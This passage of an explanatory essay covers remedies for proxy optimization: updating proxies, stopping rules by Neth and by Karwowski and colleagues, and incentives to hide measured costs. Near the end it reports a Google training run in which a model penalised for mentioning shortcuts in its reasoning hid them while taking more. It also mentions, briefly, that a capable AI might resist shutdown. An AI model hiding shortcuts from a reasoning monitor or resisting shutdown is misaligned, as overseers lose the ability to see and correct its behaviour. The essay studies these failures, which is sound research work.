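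The other remedy is to change the proxy as priorities shift. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained for each unit of the resource budget spent on it. In the feed, where the budget limits the sum of the squares, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). Revenue and quality start with a sensitivity of 1/6, and diversity and well-being with 1/10, so a proxy that counts revenue and quality works well at first. Once revenue and quality pass 5 units, diversity and well-being become more sensitive, and people should switch the proxy to them or stop optimizing.

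Updating the proxy is guaranteed to help only if the robot meets three further conditions. It must not waste resources. Otherwise it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and in the worst case people could protect themselves only by switching it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and it must not stop them from changing the proxy.

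Combining the two remedies reaches the best state. Suppose a feed has 7 units of revenue, 1 of quality, and 5 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18. The proxy should count only the least sensitive attribute, revenue, and the most sensitive, quality, while the robot holds the others constant. The robot then lowers revenue and raises quality until both are 5, which increases utility to 20.

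Neth objects that these remedies require the measurements whose absence created the problem. The platform left out well-being because it is hard to measure, but updating the proxy requires knowing when well-being has become the most sensitive attribute, and therefore how much it contributes to true utility. Freezing well-being also requires some way to tell whether it has changed. Neth asks why people would use a proxy at all if they could measure everything that matters.

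The objection is strong but not quite complete, because a platform might be able to survey its users' well-being once a year even though it can't measure the effect of every post. Occasional measurements are enough for updating the proxy, provided the feed changes slowly between them. Freezing requires more, because the robot has to predict how each action will affect well-being before it acts.

### Stopping when things get worse

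Neth suggests a less demanding rule, called *chill optimization*. People choose the best proxy they can and start optimising it. If things get worse overall, they stop, look for a better proxy and try again. They only have to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. The rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement, because the first step might already do harm.

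If students noticed at once when they became worse off, and the school raised its spending gradually, it would stop the increases soon after 25 units. But the effects may take years to appear. Suppose the school spends 5 units in its first year and adds 5 more every year, and each year's effect becomes visible three years later. Spending passes 25 in the sixth year, but students don't notice the decline until the ninth, when the school is already spending 45. The delay can also hide a decline behind an early gain, as it did when Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking.

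Neth raises other difficulties. Things may get worse for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster, and people would then stop a policy that was helping. Institutions may have legal reasons to continue with a failing measure. A capable AI system might resist being switched off.

The stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but doesn't require monitoring true utility. If the limit is 45 degrees, training stops when a step raises the proxy at less than sin 45°, or about 71 per cent, of the original rate. In the four-attribute feed, this happens just as the platform runs out of spare room, with 5 units of each attribute. If the designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 30 degrees, the platform would continue until utility had fallen to 19.3. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle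 from expert judgements of the true reward, which may be expensive but needn't cover every step of training.

The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the limit could fall, even if most would still rise. Overestimating the limit therefore gives up some reward but never causes a fall, while underestimating it can remove the protection entirely.

### Lowering the measured cost

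A measure of cost is also a proxy, and capping or penalizing it creates an incentive to lower the measure without lowering the cost. Suppose the league table caps the school's reported spending at 25. The managers could move the other 75 units to a separate company that charges students for books, meals and sport. The school would still score 100 and its students would still pay 100, but the reported cost would be 25. With a penalty weight *w* instead of a cap, hiding a unit of spending would raise the school's score by *w* points, so a heavier penalty would give the managers a stronger reason to hide spending.

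*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google. During a language model's training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a high reward without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26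 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because models often learn more of them during training anyway. The run was also small and was not used for any model that Google released.

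Google gives this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. People can still read the reasoning to look for shortcuts, and it is more likely to reveal them if the model gains nothing by leaving them out. When a cost measure is this easy to evade, reporting the cost can be safer than pricing it.
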